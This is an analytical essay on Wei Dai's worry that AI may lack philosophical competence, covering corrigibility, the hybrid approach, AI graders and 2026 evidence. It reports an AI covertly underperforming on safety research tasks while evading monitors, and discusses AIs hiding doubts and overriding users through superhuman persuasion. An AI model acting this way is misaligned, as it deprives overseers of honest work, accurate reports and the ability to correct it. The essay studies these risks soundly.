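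Dai thought some other designs could at least repair the damage later. Shah asked why a corrigible AI and its overseer couldn't adopt one of those designs when they needed it. Dai answered that any corruption before the switch would probably never be undone. This is plausible, because people whose values have changed will usually judge the change by their new values and see nothing to repair. Shah removed from his newsletter a statement that he was most optimistic about corrigibility and expected it to "just work". He was still optimistic, but said he did not have good arguments for his optimism.

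### The hybrid approach

Dai's intended repair was the hybrid approach he proposed in *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (2018). The AI's final goal would refer to whatever idealised humans would settle on after reflecting in a safe environment, so that later corruption of real users could be undone. The idealised humans might be detailed computer emulations of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual world where no powerful outsider could manipulate them.

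An early AI would not have enough computing power to work out what the idealised humans would want. Dai's solution was to give it a hint that it can serve the final goal by learning from actual people. At first it would behave much like an AI that learns its values from its users. If those users later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised humans would want.

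Shah said that he would often trust real people in the actual circumstances more than idealised people reasoning about those circumstances from afar. Christiano answered that the idealised people can choose to have any experience they think would improve their judgement, and Shah accepted this. Christiano mentioned two remaining difficulties. Idealised people might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently because of it. They might also selfishly favour themselves and neglect the real people they are supposed to represent, a point he credited to Dai.

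When an AI using the hybrid approach stops relying on its users, they will usually think that their values are fine. Dai suggested that the AI could undo their corruption "by using superhuman persuasion or some other method", which would look like manipulation to them. If the designers had specified the idealised humans badly, the AI would be overriding sound objections, and its users could no longer correct it. The approach therefore protects against corrupted users by giving up some of the human control that makes deferral attractive. Dai presented it as worth investigating and said that implementing it might still involve hard philosophical problems.

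### When people do not want to reflect

By 2021 Dai and Christiano had put rough numbers on their disagreement. Dai thought that people could easily lose more than 50% of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. Neither showed a calculation. Despite his lower estimate, Christiano rated the problem as about as important as AI alignment, and estimated that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. He was most worried about people locking in a bad view, and leaned towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible.

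Dai asked why Christiano expected most people to recover from bad ideas eventually. He argued that beliefs serve partly as social signals, so standards of reasoning may drift as fashions in clothing do. In the past, groups that happened on better standards could outcompete the rest. If AIs take over the competing, as Christiano proposed, nothing obvious would correct the drift. Christiano had made a similar point against his own plan, under which communities would no longer lose influence by reasoning badly. But he saw little empirical support for widespread, permanent decline, and Dai agreed that direct evidence about the far future was hard to find.

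In *Morality is Scary*, published the same year, Dai questioned whether most people would use the time to reflect. He worried alignment researchers assume other people resemble moral philosophers, who suspect they are confused about morality and are willing to reason their way out. He thought Will Storr's book *The Status Game* described most people better. On Storr's account, people display virtue to gain standing in their group, and mistake the group's rules for universal facts. One of Storr's examples is a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. An AI that faithfully served people like this might help them compete harder for moral status. Dai wrote that part of him was more scared of many futures in which "alignment is solved" than of one in which an AI wipes out biological life.

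Several readers thought Dai had drawn the line in the wrong place. One said that nearly everyone's morality works this way, including that of moral philosophers, whose group awards status for different things. Dai agreed, and worried that AI advisers would disrupt that group's status game too. The same commenter then argued that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that status competition affects only the values they pretend to have. If so, an AI that learned the real values would not amplify the pretence. Dai asked for evidence, and the commenter offered some links and appealed generally to theories of signalling. Storr's examples show how much moral codes vary between societies, but not whether people have more stable values beneath those codes.

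The commenter also proposed a limit on how bad things could get. Everyone's interests would be included in a bargain, and everyone would die if it failed, so nobody would accept an outcome worse than death. Each person might then receive a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they liked. Dai asked what would happen if a large group wanted to simulate someone they hated to punish that person. The commenter answered by proposing a first round of bargaining that ignores people's preferences about each other's lives. Dai also noticed that people's representatives would gain by pretending tolerable outcomes were worse than death, and that if enough of them did so, no acceptable outcome might be left. The commenter conceded that this part of the scheme was not very satisfactory.

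Even if the bargain worked, Dai thought that a utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, would be bitterly disappointed. He guessed that private utopias would fall about midway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. For illustration, if extinction were worth 1 unit and the best future 10^20, private utopias would be worth about 10^10, or one ten-billionth of the best. The commenter was not a utilitarian and did not mind. Dai was not one either, but he thought that something close to utilitarianism might turn out to be right, and he did not want the world to rule it out before he knew.

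Another reader pointed out that people with a superintelligent, aligned AI could keep changing their minds. Dai asked what would happen if those people wanted the AI to make them more moral, and thought that being more moral partly meant having fewer doubts about their current beliefs. The reader knew of no reason why this couldn't happen, but hoped that an AI would tell people the moral truth if they asked for it. That hope depends on a moral truth existing, the AI finding it, and people wanting to ask.

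In a later discussion, a supporter of corrigible AI proposed a way to deal with the problem. Society would first bring everyone up to a high standard of living, then search worldwide for philosophical talent and let those selected work in isolation from public pressure. To keep them honest, it could form twenty separate groups, pick one at random, and act on that group's conclusions only after thirty years. Another participant objected that this moves the alignment problem from the AI to whatever institution controls it. The talent search would also need a test of philosophical competence. The proposal would validate that test against outside assessors' rankings of philosophers, so the assessors would already have to recognise good philosophy.

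## Will AI become good at philosophy without a theory of it?

Dai's objection would matter less if AI systems became good at philosophy simply by getting better at everything else. They could then warn people about value corruption and work on metaphilosophy themselves. In 2019, Shah thought AI might well improve in this way, but Dai thought it was risky to count on it.

### The gap between technology and philosophy

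Dai started from the premise that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people had made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrived, he expected AI to speed up technology much more than philosophy. In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Shah replied that technology already moves faster than philosophy, so the question is whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He doubted it, because developers seemed likely to produce AI by a process somewhat like the one that produced humans, and he expected it to have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. He added that philosophy might even have an advantage, because much of its literature is online, while new technology usually requires real-world experiments that yield little data.

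Dai answered that there are probably at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical ones. Dai thought it mattered more that science has ground truth. A battery built on a wrong theory doesn't hold its charge, and ethics has no comparable test. Developers can therefore push AI much harder in science without it going "off the rails". Dai also expected companies to spend more on technical ability than on philosophical ability because customers want it more.

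Shah agreed about ground truth, at least for AI that works on these subjects directly. Dai agreed that AI might acquire philosophical ability for the same unknown reason that humans did. But he asked what people would do if human-level AI arrived without that ability, and how they could tell an AI that was helping them from one that was leading them astray. Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's position but stayed optimistic, partly because philosophy seemed to have improved the world over the past few centuries faster than technology had disrupted it. He admitted that people would believe this even if their ancestors' values had been corrupted.

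### Philosophy and six-fingered hands

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on the problem. He described four people he knew. One expected the first powerful AI to make it possible to run human minds as software, and planned to leave philosophy to those minds. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. The other two took the problem seriously but worked on something else.

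A commenter objected that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, so good philosophy needs constant feedback from reality, such as from building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had answered that way. The commenter replied that acting in the world had clarified many things, including their own values. Acting in the world plausibly helps people understand themselves, but they can't learn from a company's success or failure how to weigh the welfare of people five hundred years from now.

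Dai's best-known illustration came the next year, in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators could produce beautiful landscapes but often gave people six fingers. Hands take many poses, and most photographs show them small and blurred, so the training data contained few useful examples. Dai thought philosophy had the same problem, since good philosophical writing is scarce and much of what is called philosophy is unhelpful. Hands could be fixed because anyone can spot a bad one, developers can photograph more of them, and people understand how hands work, but Dai could find no equivalent for philosophy.

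A commenter pointed out that "no training data" might mean either that good examples of philosophy exist but are hard to collect, or that people can't tell good philosophy from bad, so there is nothing to collect. Dai thought either was possible. Money could solve the first problem but not the second.

Another commenter asked why AI wouldn't learn philosophy by default from existing writing and human ratings. If it didn't, people would notice, and they wouldn't hand power to AI they knew to be incompetent, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. If people couldn't tell, philosophy would be one example of a general problem, along with economic policy design: how to train AI whose work is good and doesn't just look good.

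Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. He was more worried about AI built to persuade, and about people permanently locking in their current values to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. In another discussion he accepted that almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy at the time, but he expected the danger to come later, when AI seemed to have improved more than it had. The comparison with mathematicians doesn't address this danger, because people can check proofs.

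### Carlsmith on capability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, agrees with much of Dai's view. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he describes philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AI will have to do constantly. He wants AI to do this in ways humans would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept like honesty, but people would still care how AI did it.

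Carlsmith separates the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. He thinks the capability will probably come by default, since a superintelligent AI would know very well how humans extend their concepts. The disposition is harder to get, because the AI must also use that knowledge rather than reason in some other way. Training for this may be unusually difficult, because developers can't check ethical answers against later events, as they can when they grade forecasters on old questions.

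However, Carlsmith thinks people only need to take the next few steps well. They don't have to solve these problems now, or "meta-solve" them by knowing which procedure would solve them. He argues that an AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and that people often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe. He would first build AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, then use it to help with the delicate questions.

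Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation, where a highly capable AI would face cases unlike any that people know. Like Dai, he thinks asking people may not help. If the AI can predict that a user will give opposite answers depending on how it presents a question, the wording of any request for guidance could also determine the answer. In other cases there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for a human to understand. He thinks systematic manipulation of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. People can't wait for AI to help them solve this problem, because the AI systems that helped would already be able to manipulate them.

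Dai thought the essay understated the difficulties. He replied with five points:

1. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and nothing trustworthy lies beneath it. If AI overtakes people in most fields but lags in philosophy, it may be too late to stop.
2. Human judgements do not seem safe as a target for superhuman optimisation.
3. Methods that use AI to help people supervise stronger AI have been underwhelming so far, and seem to face special difficulties in philosophy.
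4. AI may look philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy in time.
5. People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone, have AI reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find some compromise.

Carlsmith had proposed training on the best human examples, using the best human judges, and running experiments to see how AI systems behave when they reflect on their values. The experiments are feasible and could reveal a lot about where an AI's reflection leads, but they can't show that it leads to the right place, and most of Dai's points stem from that gap. Carlsmith had anticipated the fifth point by comparing "whose version of philosophy?" with the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to, but he took no strong stand on either question.

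### Is philosophy so different from science?

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from each other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) infers that AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy if the methods largely overlap. Many copies of an AI could also divide the work if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. The post's author had leaned towards Williamson's view six months earlier, but by the time of writing thought Dai was more likely to be right.

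Dai replied that mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, which formalises learning from evidence using the universal prior. He said these are far from perfect, but that philosophy has nothing remotely like them. He asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its methods so much less well.

This is weaker evidence than Dai suggests. Kidney specialists made progress without a formal theory of kidney research, and hardly any scientist uses Solomonoff induction. Philosophy's lack of results that settle disputes matters more. A commenter on an earlier version of the argument observed that an AI that decided 2 + 2 = 5 would not get far, but nothing but human opposition would stop one that adopted a terrible moral creed.

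Some philosophers reject the search for settled answers. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Daniel Kaufman (2026) argued that thousands of years of disagreement will never produce a "pile of truths", and that philosophy is closer to literature than to science. A reader replied that philosophers do accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail and why, and that AI could become superhuman at finding more of it. Dai's earlier doubts about mapping debates also apply here.

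### Using AI to judge better AI

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions. In a companion essay, *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), he gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they couldn't, he expects AI to get closer to those answers than humans would. He argues that evolution gave humans some philosophical knowledge without selecting for it, so developers who aim for it directly should do better. He adds that philosophy could advance quickly because it needs no laboratory.

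In one of his plans, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train better systems, which then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce, as it seems to be when ordinary philosophers read Derek Parfit. But that isn't true of every task, since checking that a chess move is the best one available can be as hard as finding it.

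Errors could also build up. If each round had, say, an independent 5% chance of passing on a serious error that no later round corrects, the chance of avoiding any such error over twenty rounds would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. In his Forethought interview with Adelstein, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI evaluating AI would work as well as the plan needs. The two also discussed how graders who reject conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre.

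Studies of current AI graders give some reason for this doubt. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) invited the researchers behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had derived from their papers, and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with these experts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A grader with that preference would be a poor starting point, though neither result is about philosophy.

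Adelstein also describes Carl Shulman's plan to train superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. Developers would see which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, then trust those systems on the rest. This would exclude reasoners who are careless or overconfident in general. But two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether simplicity counts in favour of a moral theory, and the test would not show which was right. Adelstein acknowledges that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions.

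### Could alignment training suppress sound doubts?

In 2026 Dai gave another reason to fear that developers might make AI worse at philosophy while trying to make it safe. Nobody has settled what values are or whether any moral truths are objective, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about both. But an AI with that uncertainty can't be sure it ought to serve human wishes. If there is an objective morality, for example, it may sometimes require something else.

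Training that rewards firm commitment to human wishes may therefore penalise this line of thought. Dai suggested that an AI might come to deny that morality is objective because that view causes the least trouble. Alternatively, it might claim to be uncertain but never question its own values, or it might hide its doubts. He thought corrigibility had a similar problem because the AI would have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters. He had only recently noticed the argument and was unsure how much it should change his views.

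One reply was that different AIs could do different jobs. Some could research philosophy without applying the results to themselves, others could plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others could simply follow instructions. The person who proposed this wasn't sure it would remove the conflict, but it would at least let a research system question obedience without having to act on its answer. Somebody would still have to decide which findings the planning systems should use, and if that is a person, the outcome again depends on human philosophical judgement.

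OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, which it acted on without openly refusing, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The case is relevant to Dai's worry because a model's doubts can affect its work without its overseers noticing. It does not test that worry, because OpenAI did not find the exact cause or measure whether alignment training had made the model's philosophical reasoning worse.

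### What the models of 2026 can do

AI has advanced in mathematics about as fast as anyone who stressed the importance of ground truth could have expected. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026), but philosophy papers can't be checked this way.

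METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that AI is also improving on tasks that are hard to score (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). This counts against a simple version of Dai's view, in which AI improves only where it gets quick feedback. It is weaker evidence about philosophy, because research that is hard to score today may still visibly succeed or fail later.

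*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tests philosophical ability directly by ranking models on how well they judge philosophical arguments. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company (GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, for example), and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The researchers had worried that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. The ranking shows no sign that any such harm outweighed other improvements, but it can't isolate the effect of safety training because newer models differ in many other ways.

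In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophers rated anonymous answers from human experts and AI each year. By 2025, the AI answers averaged 4.35 and the human answers 3.91. The AI answers scored higher on all six measures, including depth and originality, even though the philosophers had become more critical of the idea that AI could really think.

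After that result, it is hard to argue that AI writes obviously bad philosophy. Adelstein estimates that current models are worse than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates, which may be too low for short answers. But blind ratings measure what impresses philosophers, so they can't distinguish an AI that reasons better than the experts from one that has learned what experts like to read. Dai's warning about superficial competence is about this difference.

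The *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) will also test AI on longer work. It invited essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers will announce results at the end of January 2027. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separately tests whether models understand theories of law and whether they can apply them in legal reasoning. This is closer to what Carlsmith wants, since an AI that can explain a theory of manipulation may still fail to use it during a conversation.

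### Pausing, and for how long

Dai's main hopes for a good future have been a lasting pause in AI development and AI that is both aligned and philosophically competent. His argument about alignment training weakens the second hope, so more depends on a pause. After replying to Carlsmith, he noticed that a pause might still be possible once AI has overtaken people in most fields, but only if the AI systems realised they were bad at philosophy and understood the implications. He expects AI to lack this insight by default, though it may be easier to instil than philosophical competence.

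One critic was happy for some people to work on metaphilosophy but wanted a much narrower goal than solving every problem or finding a perfect ground truth. The critic feared that Dai and others would construct an unsolvable problem, then use its unsolvability to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause. Another participant thought many philosophical problems cannot be solved in a fully general way, but was much less bothered by this than Dai was.

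In one discussion, Dai asked for an account of how to reflect on values that is so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. No philosophical theory has ever met that standard, and a pause that lasted until one did might never end. Elsewhere he accepts that there may be no general method for solving every problem, and says people could at least try to understand what humans are doing when they make slow progress on confusing questions. A pause with that goal could end without universal agreement, but somebody would have to judge when the understanding was good enough.
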